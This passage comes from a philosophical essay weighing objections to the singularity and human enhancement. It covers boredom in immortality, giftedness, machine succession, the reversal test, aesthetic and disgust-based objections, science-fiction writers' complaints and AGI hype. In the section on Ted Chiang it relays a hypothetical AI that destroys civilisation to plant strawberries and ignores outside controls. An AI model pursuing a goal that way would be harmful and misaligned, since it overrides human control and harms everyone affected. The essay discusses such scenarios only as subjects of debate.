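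6. So he has no good reason to want to live for ever.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer objected to the prediction of boredom. People lose the desire to repeat some pleasures, such as climbing a mountain to prove that they can. But they return to good food, music, sex and friendship, and may never tire of them if they space them out. Williams could answer that such pleasures are no reason to go on living for someone who has lost every larger project, but many retired people seem to find them reason enough.

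Gorman reinterprets Williams's argument to avoid the usual objections, but still thinks it supports only the weaker conclusion that, although some people with special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. How much this should worry anyone depends on whether they could later choose to die. Makropulos could, by giving up the elixir. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) examines the exchange between Williams and a later critic, Timothy Chappell, and finds that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. That seems right, given that the oldest person on record died at 122.

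The argument is also weaker against medicine that stops ageing, because people could still die in accidents. If their risk of death stayed at one in 2,000 a year, roughly what healthy young adults in rich countries face, they would live 2,000 years on average, and half of them would die within about 1,390 years. Such lives would be very long but not endless, and Williams gave no figure for when boredom sets in.

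### Sandel on gifts and mastery

Williams asked whether a person would enjoy the promised future. In *The Case against Perfection* (2004), the political philosopher Michael Sandel examined how pursuing it affects people. He was writing about genetic enhancement, and set aside the usual worries about safety and fairness.

Sandel starts from the fact that people did not make their own talents and, so far, have not designed their children. He calls this the "giftedness" of life, and thinks that people who appreciate it are better for it. Parents learn humility from children they did not choose, and the talented have some reason to share their rewards with those who had worse luck. Sandel compares this with insurance. Healthy people pay into a common pool because they don't know who will fall ill, and if they all knew their genetic prospects, the lucky ones would leave. He argues that enhancement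 would weaken the reason to share in the same way, because people who can choose their abilities will see success as wholly their own doing and failure as a fault. He concludes that people lose something by trying to master human nature, even when they succeed.

A gift normally has a giver, so critics suspect that Sandel's argument has a hidden theological premise. Sandel denies this, noting that fans who speak of an athlete's gift mean only that he did not produce it entirely by training. This defence works, but it makes the argument depend on a prediction about attitudes. Vaccination greatly increased people's control over which children live, but there is little sign that parents love their children less humbly than they did in 1700.

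The philosopher Frances Kamm objected that a person can want the results of enhancement without wanting mastery for its own sake, just as a patient can want to be well without wishing to dominate nature. Nature produces cancers as well as talents. Sandel accepts medicine because it restores normal functions, so he needs a firm line between restoring and enhancing. Ageing is an awkward case for him because it is normal yet causes much of the disease that doctors treat.

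His objection gets stronger as the promised control becomes more complete. A vaccinated daughter is still someone her parents did not design, but if they could specify her temperament, tastes and intelligence, most of what they found in her would be what they had chosen.

### Nussbaum on goods that depend on limits

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum supplies the argument missing from the Pope's second claim. Her essay *Transcending Humanity* (1990) considers the goddess Calypso's offer to Odysseus of an ageless and deathless life with her. He chooses instead to sail home to Penelope, who will grow old. Most readers think he is right, and Nussbaum explains why.

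1. People value courage, generosity, justice and a certain kind of love.
2. Each of these answers to some need or danger. A soldier shows courage by risking his life, and a host is generous with food that he could have kept for himself.
3. Beings who could neither die nor lack anything could not have these goods in a form that people would recognise. Homer's gods, who risk nothing, are frivolous by comparison.
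4. So anyone who wishes away every limit also wishes away much of what he values.

She thinks people should still try to overcome some limits and become healthier, wiser or longer-lived within a human life, but she opposes the wish to leave that kind of life altogether.

The argument shows that some goods need limits, but not that people should keep the limits for the sake of the goods. A firefighter's courage is admirable, but she would be glad of fewer fires, and it would make no sense to start some to keep her brave. Ending ageing would also not end all danger, since people who never grew old could still lose friends, fail at their work, fall ill or die in accidents. In *The Damage of Death* (2013), Nussbaum herself retracted much of the argument and treated claims that death makes life valuable as false consolations.

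### Being replaced

The arguments so far concern humans who live longer or gain new powers. Moravec instead expected humanity to fade out. In *Mind Children* he compared intelligent machines to offspring who would make their own way while humanity declined like an aged parent. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later urged people to prepare for such a succession instead of resisting it. At the launch of the encyclical, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, attacked the belief that humanity "has reached its expiration date", Religion News Service reported.

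The objection is obvious if machines kill people to make room, but harder to make if humanity dies out peacefully. In the peaceful case, people have fewer children in each generation, the last people die comfortably in old age, and machines that are wiser and kinder than any human carry on. Nobody has suffered an injustice, so critics have to explain what is wrong with this outcome.

The machines may experience nothing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described such a world as a "Disneyland without children", full of marvels with nobody to enjoy them. Since no one knows how to establish that a machine is conscious, this possibility is a strong reason to delay succession but not to reject it, and a defender of succession can accept the delay.

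The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing that goes beyond how much value it contains, so they should not exchange it for a slightly better substitute. For example, parents can recognize that another girl is more gifted than their daughter and still refuse to swap them. The principle applies well to humanity, even if the machines that would replace it were conscious and happy. It allows an exchange when the gain is large enough, and believers in succession think the gain would be enormous, but they would have to explain why the machines could not exist alongside people.

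Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) shows how much the living have at stake. He imagines that everyone alive will have a normal lifespan but no more children will ever be born. He conjectures that people would soon lose interest in much of what they now do, because those activities depend on others coming after them. Machine heirs would preserve some of these activities and make others pointless. A mathematician might be content for machines to extend her proofs, but a doctor looking for a cure for childhood leukaemia would have no patients left to cure.

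### A paradise with no one thinking in it

Humans could also disappear from one another's lives. Holly Elmore, who campaigns against current AI development, recounts talking with an Anthropic engineer who expected most interactions after the Singularity to be simulated. Each person would live in a private Matrix and choose what the copies of their friends wanted.

Most people who dislike this idea do so because they want their real friends. Two theories of mind support a stranger objection, that the inhabitant would eventually have no thoughts at all. The objection begins with Descartes, who imagined that a demon might be deceiving him about everything. Some philosophers, notably James Conant, reply that a mind so completely cut off would have no beliefs, not even false ones, because a creature needs some contact with a world before it can be wrong about it.

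Robert Brandom and John McDowell explain this contact differently. For Brandom, to believe something is to take on a commitment in a practice where others can ask for reasons and object to the answers. For McDowell, thought depends on an ability to perceive and act in surroundings that one has to cope with. The private paradise seems to provide neither, because its simulated friends never object and its surroundings change to suit every wish. If either theory is right, the paradise's inhabitant would be like the demon's victim, and would not be deceived, unhappy or happy.

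The conclusion depends on the theories, and many philosophers would reject those theories before accepting it. Chalmers has argued that a simulated world can be a real environment for those who live in it, in which case their beliefs about it are mostly true. McDowell allows that memories might give a mind a "tenuous foothold", and people who enter from outside would have such memories, though minds created inside would not. The argument does not apply to people who spend only part of each day in a simulation. Designers could also easily fix the problem by letting the simulated friends disagree, at least on Brandom's theory, which allows for machines that reason.

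### The reversal test

The best reply to many value objections is that they may reflect status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. This reply does not depend on a rival theory of the good life. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspected that the bias is common among opponents of human enhancement. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of the customers with the reliable service chose to keep it, and about 58 percent of those with the unreliable service kept theirs. Fewer than 6 percent in each group preferred what the other had.

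To detect this bias in ethics, they propose a procedure.

1. Take a quantity that someone thinks it would be bad to increase, such as intelligence or length of life.
2. Ask whether it would be good to reduce it.
3. If that would be bad too, the critic is claiming that the present value is better than those on either side. Ask him why.
4. If he has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that a quantity can take many values, and a small step either way makes things worse at only a few of them. It would be a coincidence if the value people happen to have were one of those few.

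In *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Leon Kass, worried that life might lose some of its worth if it were so long that its end was out of sight. The council then asked whether people already live too long and should reverse some of the past century's gains, which came to thirty years in the United States. It said that it would not favour this, but also that it did not consider the present average ideal, and it took the question no further. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council owed readers an argument. If 150 years would be too many and 50 too few, something must explain why about 80 is right. The worry about an end out of sight doesn't explain it, because a thirty-year-old today can already ignore death for decades.

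They also propose a double reversal test for critics who object that change is disruptive. Suppose that an environmental threat is about to shorten healthy lives, and doctors can permanently offset the effect by slowing ageing. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the threat fades, so lives will now become longer than they ever were. People could take up heavy smoking to keep their lives at the old length. Anyone who thinks this absurd has accepted the longer lives, along with whatever disruption they bring.

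### How critics can answer it

The test moves the burden of proof, and some critics can meet it. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller. Buildings, clothes and cars fit people of the present height, and replacing them would cost money for no obvious benefit, so the present height may well be best. A critic of longer lives can similarly say that people have fitted careers, marriages and pensions to current lifespans. This is a decent answer for a small gain in lifespan, but it weakens as the gain grows, because people rearrange their institutions once and keep the extra years.

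Natural selection has probably tuned the ratio of heart size to body size well, but it is a poor guide to the best lifespan, because it favours those who leave descendants, whether or not they enjoy their old age.

A more promising answer is that longer lives would slow turnover. If judges, professors and dictators stayed in place for centuries, new ideas and new governments would take longer to arrive. This harm would be permanent. The critic must still explain why the present rate of turnover is about right. He could argue that shorter lives waste experience while longer ones entrench power, and then look for evidence of where the balance lies. That would satisfy the test, which requires only that he not defend the status quo for its own sake.

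Inequality is a special case. Bostrom and Ord respond to the worry that only the rich could buy a treatment that makes them cleverer by asking whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead. Few people will say yes. But they concede that the question works less well for a person of average means, because changing her position in either direction makes society less equal.

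Clarke (2016) argues that opponents of enhancement can meet the burden in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. He distinguishes the fear that an enhancement will succeed and have bad effects from the fear that the attempt will backfire. The test assumes a safe method, so it addresses only the first fear. He also questions one of their examples, in which a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debates whether to acquire modern intelligence but cannot foresee music, humour or poetry. Clarke agrees that the tribe's members would probably live longer, but sees no good reason to think that they would be happier.

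Some of the philosophers above pass the test easily. Sandel apparently thinks parents already control too much, so he would welcome less control, and Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass. Williams thought that death usually comes too early or too late, and never claimed that people die at the best time. The test does not apply to the peaceful replacement of humanity, because that is not an increase or decrease in anything.

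The greatest difficulty for defenders of the singularity is the size of the change. Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Expanding a mind a billionfold is a far larger change than adding five years to a life. They suggest repeating the double reversal test, with one poisoning and cure after another, and challenge critics to name the point at which people should refuse the next cure. Williams could reply that small steps add up, as in gradual uploading, and can carry someone past the limit of what he has reason to want. Bostrom and Ord also compare a greatly enhanced adult with a child who grows up into a rather different person, which nobody thinks is bad for the child. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the child grows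 into a kind of life that her parents already know to be worth living.

### Purpose when machines do everything better

People who accept the longer life still have to find something to do with it. Bostrom took up this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book written as a week of lectures to students. He assumes that technology has reached its limits, that politics has gone well, and that machines do every job better than people can.

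Nick Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy", since people could still exercise, shop and bring up children. In "deep redundancy", these activities lose their point too. Nobody needs to run if a treatment produces the same fitness, or to choose a sofa if a program knows better which one they will like. A robot might be better at comforting the baby. People could still do all these things, but they would no longer need to do them to get the result.

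Bostrom replies that several sources of value would remain. One is pleasure, which he thinks serious people undervalue. Others are rich experience, such as the contemplation of beauty or truth, and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. Purpose is harder to supply, but people can create it by adopting goals that only their own efforts can meet. For example, a golfer who wants to get the ball into the hole with a club would not be helped by a machine that drops it in. Other people can also supply purposes, as when a bride wants her brother, and not a better singer, to sing at her wedding.

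The golfer example shows that people would still have something to do, but not that anything would depend on their doing it. A surgeon who takes up golf after a machine takes over her patients has lost something, even though it would be wrong to keep those patients waiting so that she could feel needed. The brother at the wedding is a better example, because his sister really would be disappointed. His purpose depends on her having wishes of her own, and the private paradise of simulated friends would take that away.

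Engineers who understood the brain could remove the feeling of boredom, but Bostrom recognizes that this would not settle whether the life was in fact boring. Williams had already argued that boredom can be a way of perceiving how little one's surroundings offer. On that view, a drug against boredom would block the perception without improving the surroundings. Elina Makropulos would have felt much better on such a drug, but there would still have been nothing she wanted to do.

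## What aesthetic objections claim

People often find a promised future ugly or silly before they have asked whether it is possible or good. Annalee Newitz opens an io9 essay with potato chips and reports an enthusiast's reasoning that sharper senses would let people give their whole attention to "the ultimate chippiness of the chip". A reader who laughs at this may think that a man with such a crude picture of the future has probably reasoned badly about it elsewhere. The reader may also think that it is wrong to use godlike powers to enjoy snacks, even if nobody can yet say why, or that a world built to this man's taste would be a poor place to live.

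Each belief needs its own evidence. Bad taste is a sign of bad reasoning only if tasteless forecasts fail more often than tasteful ones. Distaste is a sign of moral wrongs only if people who later examine what disgusted them usually find that it harmed or degraded someone. To learn whether a world would be a poor place to live, critics have to look at daily life there, including the lives of people who grew up in it. Critics rarely say which of these beliefs they mean. Lanier, for example, simply called some of his reasons for leaving computers outside the circle of empathy "esthetic".

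### Bad taste and bad reasoning

Newitz's complaint is mainly about reasoning. The enthusiast expected "turbo versions of everything we love", but Newitz thinks "the future isn't the present on steroids". Penicillin cured infections that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria then evolved resistance to it. Pamphleteers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries predicted an age of leisure, but Friedrich Engels walked through industrial Manchester and found people living in misery and filth. What people wanted also changed, and many people now work to undo the effects of industry.

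Here the bad taste does reflect a mistake, because the enthusiast assumed that technology would change everything except what he liked to eat. But Newitz exaggerates when writing that penicillin left people just as vulnerable to disease in the long run, since few people in rich countries now die of an infected cut. Newitz also writes that it is only a slight exaggeration to say people no longer live on the planet of 1750. Newitz therefore accepts that technology can transform the world, and denies only that the result will be paradise.

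Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), reacted more strongly to Kurzweil and Moravec. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, he compared their books to good food blended with dog excrement and called them "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas". He thought the rubbish was hard to separate from the good ideas because both writers were clever.

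If he is right that good and bad ideas are mixed together, disgust is a bad way to separate them, because it makes a reader reject them all. A reader who dismissed Moravec's *Mind Children* because it describes the simulated resurrection of the dead would also have dismissed its argument that machines will match people once computing power is cheap enough. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, considers Moravec vindicated and asks what convinced him so early that computing power mattered most.

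Some evidence suggests that a forecaster's style predicts accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. This is equally a reason to discount Kurzweil's confidence in his law of accelerating returns and a critic's certainty that every exponential curve will soon flatten.

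Temperament may explain some of the disagreement. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that where Kurzweil sees steady progress, he himself sees "a few fragile and improbable victories" over malice, stupidity and greed. He jokes that if the singularity does arrive, he expects "frequent outages and terrible customer service". Neither man's temperament is evidence about machines, although Aaronson's prediction is reasonable, since most new technologies work badly at first.

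Good taste can mislead people too. In 1596 Johannes Kepler proposed a beautiful but false theory that explained the spacing of the six known planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another. Good's argument is attractive partly because it is so short, but its brevity is no evidence that its premises are true. According to Giordano's *Chiron and the Machines of Loving Grace*, the forecaster Paul Saffo spoke at the 2007 Singularity Summit and approvingly read out a poem by Richard Brautigan in which deer stroll past computers and machines watch over everyone. Saffo hoped that poets and novelists would counter pessimism about AI. The poem's beauty is no reason to think that real machines would look after people or animals.

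### Awe at large numbers

Eighteenth-century philosophers called a thing sublime if its size or power overwhelmed people who saw it, as a mountain or a storm does. In *American Technological Sublime* (1994), the historian David Nye describes how Americans came to feel this awe at things they had built, such as railways, the Brooklyn Bridge, skyscrapers and the rockets of the Apollo programme. The feeling fades as an object becomes familiar, so engineers have to keep offering the public something bigger.

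The singularity is about as big as such an object could be, and it cannot become familiar because nobody has seen it. Some readers look for the feeling. One commenter on *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story* compares reading a novel about the singularity to a drug high he has been chasing since an earlier book.

Critics charge that believers mistake their awe at the singularity for evidence. Nordmann (2008) writes in *Singular Simplicity* that the idea's "bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity". On this view, a reader told of a mind expanded a billionfold is too impressed to ask how anyone would expand it.

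Bess, in *Appendix L*, a supplement to his book on human enhancement, does the sums instead. He takes literally Kurzweil's claim that progress, measured from the year 2000, will double in fourteen years, then in another seven, and so on. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time is

14 + 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 28 years,

so progress would have doubled infinitely often by 2028. Bess says that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd", and the literal version does. But as Aaronson notes, Kurzweil expects his curves to stop at fundamental physical limits. That moves the argument to where those limits lie, and a feeling of awe cannot locate them.

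People who feel no awe at a steep curve can also misjudge it. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to continue it. The correct value after five more years is about 22,000, and most people guessed far too low. Kurzweil is therefore right that intuition underestimates exponential growth. Someone unimpressed by a steep curve may make a larger error than someone awed by it, and both would do better to calculate the growth than to rely on their reaction.

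### Complaints from science-fiction writers

The programmer Cegłowski thinks people who fear superintelligence need better science fiction, and recommends Stanisław Lem. Several science fiction writers are tired of the singularity as a story.

Charles Stross made his name partly with *Accelerando* (2005), a novel about a family that lives through the singularity, and many readers assumed he believed in it. Stross (2011), in *Three arguments against the singularity*, summed up his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist". His reasons are mostly forecasts. He thinks people want machines that do human work, but not machines with motives of their own. For example, he doesn't want his self-driving car to argue about where to go. He therefore expects AI with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He admits he cannot prove that a sudden takeoff or uploading is impossible.

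In *Stross on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He pointed out that even if AI differs from people in the ways Stross expects, little follows about when it will arrive or how fast it will improve. He also suspected that Stross felt revulsion at being associated with fans of the singularity. Stross more or less confirmed this in a comment, writing that he was not convinced that the singularity wouldn't happen, but was "deathly tired" of people demanding to know when they could upload.

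Hanson's criticism is fair, but Stross also gives practical advice that does not depend on his forecasts. He says these ideas offer little help in building a good life, especially if they turn out to be false, and that it would be unwise to live as though they will come true in his lifetime. Someone who neglects their health because they expect to upload their mind will be badly off if the technology arrives late.

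The novelist Karl Schroeder dislikes the singularity as a story. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, he says that its "deep logic" gives intelligence a magical power to transform things, and he traces this to the habit of mind that once credited fairies with painting the dew on the grass. He prefers a story he calls the Rewilding, in which evolution designs without a designer. This is a choice between myths, and the objection would be stronger with something like Kelly's argument that thinking cannot replace experiments.

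*About the “Singularity”* (Kenyon Review, 2013) argues that the singularity should be judged as science fiction. It says such prophecies get the future wrong but reveal what their authors and admirers hope and fear, and it describes this one as "like a fair to middling movie, remade". That may be good criticism, but people deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence still need to know how likely it is.

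Ted Chiang's December 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* starts with an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI given the task of picking strawberries destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang asks why this plot appeals to Silicon Valley.

1. Superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could equally well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that does nothing but prove theorems.
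2. Technologists instead imagine a machine that grows exponentially, crushes its rivals and ignores every outside control.
3. Technology start-ups try to behave in just this way.
4. So the technologists have unconsciously modelled the machine on their own companies, and the story reflects their inability to see moderation as a virtue.

Chiang does not accuse people who warn about AI of lying. He considers the idea that they spread fear to distract the public from their own conduct, but notes that Mark Zuckerberg, who would have benefited from such a distraction, was complacent about AI.

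The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that people can find such resemblances anywhere. He says the same method could show that physicists invented black holes because star professors suck up university funds. He also disputes the history, since the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and technology billionaires took it up later. He accepts that corporations resemble the imagined machines, because both pursue one goal and disregard everything else people value. But he doesn't find this similarity reassuring, because fusion power plants would resemble stars and nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build one.

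Alexander is right that Chiang's diagnosis does not show that the danger is unreal. Chiang's only direct argument against the danger is that a machine clever enough to take over the world ought to be able to step back and ask whether its plan is a good idea. His own account of corporations undermines this argument, because he says that the people who run them are capable of such insight but that capitalism does not reward them for using it. If a company can have that insight and still not act on it, a machine could too. Chiang later told the podcaster Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. That view is compatible with fearing AI, since companies are building it.

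The novelist Geoff Ryman and his students at the Clarion West writing workshop had attacked science fiction's habits more broadly in 2004. Their Mundane Manifesto asked writers to stay in or near the solar system and to avoid aliens, telepathy and time travel. The blogger firecat quotes its call for a "bonfire of unexamined and unjustified SF tropes". The group feared that readers who dream of other habitable planets would take less care of Earth.

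Quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Geoff Ryman* show that the manifesto still permitted robotics, virtual realities and nanotechnology. The magazine *Interzone* was stricter when it planned an issue of Mundane stories. Its guidelines, which the novelist Swann reproduced, listed nanobots, computer consciousness and human immortality among the things that do not exist today. That rules out most of the future Kurzweil predicts. The restriction may be a useful discipline for writers, but it is no guide to what people will build, since an editor in 1900 could have listed aeroplanes and antibiotics as things that did not exist.

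Ryman's reason for the rules was partly the one Newitz gives. In Locus' *Geoff Ryman* (2011), he says that "Mundanity is about change" and complains of writers who send people between the stars without changing their society. In *On Mundane SF*, Rucker (2007) makes fun of the manifesto by imagining a student who would rather write like Jane Austen but finds science fiction easier to break into. In *It's Almost Obligatory* (2005), the critic at Asking the Wrong Questions cannot accept the movement's principles but finds that most of her recent favourites followed them.

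Amodei also shares this taste. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay that shares its title with Brautigan's last line, he objects to public figures who talk about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also wants to avoid "sci-fi baggage" because he says that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the claims seem unreal and brings in unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable. Yet he thought that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and might compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, a view that many others with this taste reject.

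He objects to the tone because he thinks it stops people from taking a sound forecast seriously. His own later essay on humanity's rite of passage is also grand in tone, but his position is consistent, so critics who share his distaste cannot count that distaste as a reason to reject his forecast.

### Whether disgust can perceive a wrong

In 1997, soon after scientists announced the cloning of a sheep, Leon Kass argued against human cloning in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. He granted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he held that in crucial cases repugnance expresses wisdom that people cannot fully articulate through reason. His examples include father-daughter incest, even with consent, and eating human flesh. Most people condemn these without needing proof that they are wrong, and would distrust anyone who asked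 for it. A reader repelled by the idea of Moravec's robot surgeon gradually uploading a person could appeal to the same wisdom.

The usual reply is that repugnance has often reflected prejudice. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), Nussbaum argues that disgust expresses a fear of contamination, which people have repeatedly directed at Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes. Kass himself opposed in vitro fertilisation in the early 1970s. More than ten million children have since been born through it, and hardly anyone finds them repugnant.

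Psychologists have also produced disgust with no moral cause. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt (2005) hypnotised students to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word such as "often". The students then judged misdeeds more harshly if the description contained their word. A few condemned a student representative who had only picked topics for discussion. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) pooled many experiments on disgust unrelated to what was being judged, they found at most a small effect on moral judgement, so such disgust probably doesn't mislead people very often.

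Kass can fairly answer that slaveholders and eugenicists had arguments, so reason has a bad record too. Repugnance is best used as a prompt to look for a wrong. People who examine their repugnance at incest will find that a father has exploited his child's dependence on him, while those who examine their repugnance at interracial marriage will find only prejudice. Repugnance at Moravec's surgeon leads to Proudfoot's argument that a copy is someone else, so the operation may kill the patient. That argument does not depend on how the operation looks. It is hard to find anyone the potato chips would wrong.

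Hofstadter's distress at machine-composed music is harder to classify. In 1979 he wrote that a program able to compose as movingly as Chopin or Bach would have to make its own way through the world, "feeling every moment of it". In the 1990s he came across a program by the composer David Cope that analysed a composer's scores and recombined their patterns into new pieces. Hofstadter had one of its imitation Chopin mazurkas and a real one played at the Eastman School of Music, and most of the audience took the imitation for the original. He hated the program and said it threatened what he most cherished about humanity. He feared that Chopin, or music, or the human mind was much shallower than he had thought.

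It is hard to say who was wronged. The audience did not know which piece was which, but Hofstadter would have been upset even if the pieces had been labeled correctly. He seems to have felt a loss because the music was evidence against a belief he treasured. His taste had misled him about what machines could do, since the program had never lived a life. He could still reply that Chopin had lived one, and that the program was rearranging what Chopin made of his life.

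### Whether it would be a poor place to live

Hofstadter told Horgan in 2025, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that the pursuit of beauty had dominated even his work in physics. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* reports that he avoided mainstream AI as "trickery". When the computer Deep Blue played excellent chess, he asked "so what?", since it showed nothing about how people play. In a 2008 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that a world with AI "would be too alien for me" and that he preferred computers to stay very stupid. He has since changed his mind about what they can do, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, and finds the prospect terrifying.

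His 2008 remark is about himself, and nobody is better placed to make it, but it is weaker evidence about people born later. Newitz's observation that wants change counts against the critics here, because a farmer from 1750 would probably find Tokyo unbearable, while millions of people like living there. Yet people also get used to bad surroundings, so residents' lack of complaint is weak evidence that their surroundings are good.

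Researchers can look for effects that residents do not notice. In 1984 Roger Ulrich compared 46 patients recovering from gallbladder surgery in a Pennsylvania hospital. Half had windows facing trees, and half had windows facing a brick wall. Those who could see trees went home almost a day earlier on average and took fewer strong painkillers. The study was small, but it suggests that ugliness can harm people as well as offend them. Humans evolved with other living things, and Stross similarly expects that a need for them will keep drawing uploaded minds back to the real world or to perfect simulations of it.

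Designers could give an uploaded mind any view it liked, but simulating a body and familiar surroundings takes computing power. Stross quotes a 1993 essay in which Moravec compares a human mind in a world of software to someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Moravec expected economic pressure to make many uploaded people give up their simulated bodies and surroundings. Those who kept them could not compete with those who did without, so the result could be an ugly world that none of its inhabitants would have chosen.

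## The objection that the story serves those who tell it

Some critics think competition among AI companies shapes the singularity narrative. These companies have to attract investors and fend off regulators, and talk of superintelligence helps them do both.

These critics usually claim that the narrative raises money for AI companies, gives a few people authority over everyone's future, draws attention away from the harm AI does now, and carries old ideas about superior and inferior people. Each of these four claims could be true without the others. For example, the narrative could raise money without drawing attention away from present harm. None of the claims requires that anyone is lying, since people can profit from what they sincerely believe.

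### Promises with no expiry date

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. It lasts much longer than ordinary hype, which concerns a product expected soon and ends within a few years in sales or disappointment. Belsunces Gonçalves examines statements by AGI's promoters and sorts what they leave uncertain into nine kinds. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics.

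The definition of AGI shows how such vagueness can be useful. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports that Belsunces Gonçalves cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a different test of at least $100 billion in profits. A popular chatbot might earn that much without outperforming most workers, and a system that did outperform them might earn little if a competitor gave a similar one away. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who calls AGI a term "central to their marketing efforts".

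Belsunces Gonçalves thinks venture capital explains why investors put up with this. Venture capitalists expect most of their companies to fail and rely on a few enormous successes. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 2 percent chance of becoming worth two hundred times what he pays, and will otherwise be worth nothing. His expected return is 0.02 × 200, or four times his money. He can therefore invest while believing that the company's promises are almost certainly false, and he has a reason to prefer a grand promise to a modest one.

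The paper's main evidence that this happened is the size of the investments. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in spring 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, then the largest funding round by any private technology company. Since researchers could not agree on what AGI was or whether anyone could build it, Belsunces Gonçalves infers that investors were largely investing in a story. But by spring 2025 about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, which gave investors an ordinary reason to invest. To show how much the story increased investment, someone would have to compare OpenAI with companies that sold similar products and never mentioned AGI.

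Belsunces Gonçalves also suggests that predicted dates for AGI often reflect funding cycles. This would be damaging if true, and researchers could check it by comparing each executive's forecasts with his company's funding rounds. The paper instead lists forecasts by several people, which would vary even if nobody had anything to sell. One of these forecasters, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, estimated in 2011 that AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. He was still giving that date in 2023, after Google had bought his company and its fortunes had changed several times.

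A bigger problem is that the argument relies on a technical critique. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", and cites researchers who doubt current methods. If those researchers are wrong, the promises about AGI were early advertising for a real product. In the 1840s British railway promoters made wild promises and many of their investors were ruined, but trains still run on some of the lines those investors paid for.

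Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argues for the technical premise at length in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks technology billionaires share an ideology of technological salvation that appeals to them for three reasons. It turns every human problem into a problem of technology, which is what they know about. It makes the growth of their companies a moral duty. And it promises to free them from all limits, including death and the ordinary limits on how people may treat one another.

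Becker spends much of the book arguing that the promised future will not happen, because Mars is a terrible place to live and exponential growth always ends. Jeff Bezos, for example, wants people to move into space because Earth cannot support ever-growing energy use. But if energy use grew by 3 percent a year, in about a thousand years people would need the Sun's entire output, so moving would only postpone the limit.

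Becker's moral point does not depend on these calculations. A man whose theory implies that enlarging his own company will save humanity should be suspicious of the theory, just as a judge should be suspicious of an argument for raising judges' pay. The point applies best to founders and investors. Becker also criticises people such as Yudkowsky, who warn that superintelligence will kill everyone, because they too credit it with almost unlimited power. Yet Yudkowsky wants governments to shut the companies down, which is hard to explain as a way of enlarging them. Critics often answer that a warning about a product's power also advertises it. This is plausible when the warning comes from the chief executive of an AI company, but less so when it comes from Yudkowsky, who has no such product to sell.

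### From a picture of the future to a rule

Barkett looked for a sociotechnical imaginary in essays by Altman and Amodei. Sheila Jasanoff, who defined the term, applies it only to pictures of the future that have the support of institutions as well as enthusiasts. A billionaire's vision therefore becomes an imaginary only when, for instance, ministries and legislators begin to plan around it.

The belief that bigger models bring AGI closer went through roughly these stages in the United States.

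1. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws. It showed that language models improved predictably as developers made them larger and trained them with more data and computing power.
2. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and its success persuaded many people outside the field that this improvement would continue, perhaps as far as AGI.
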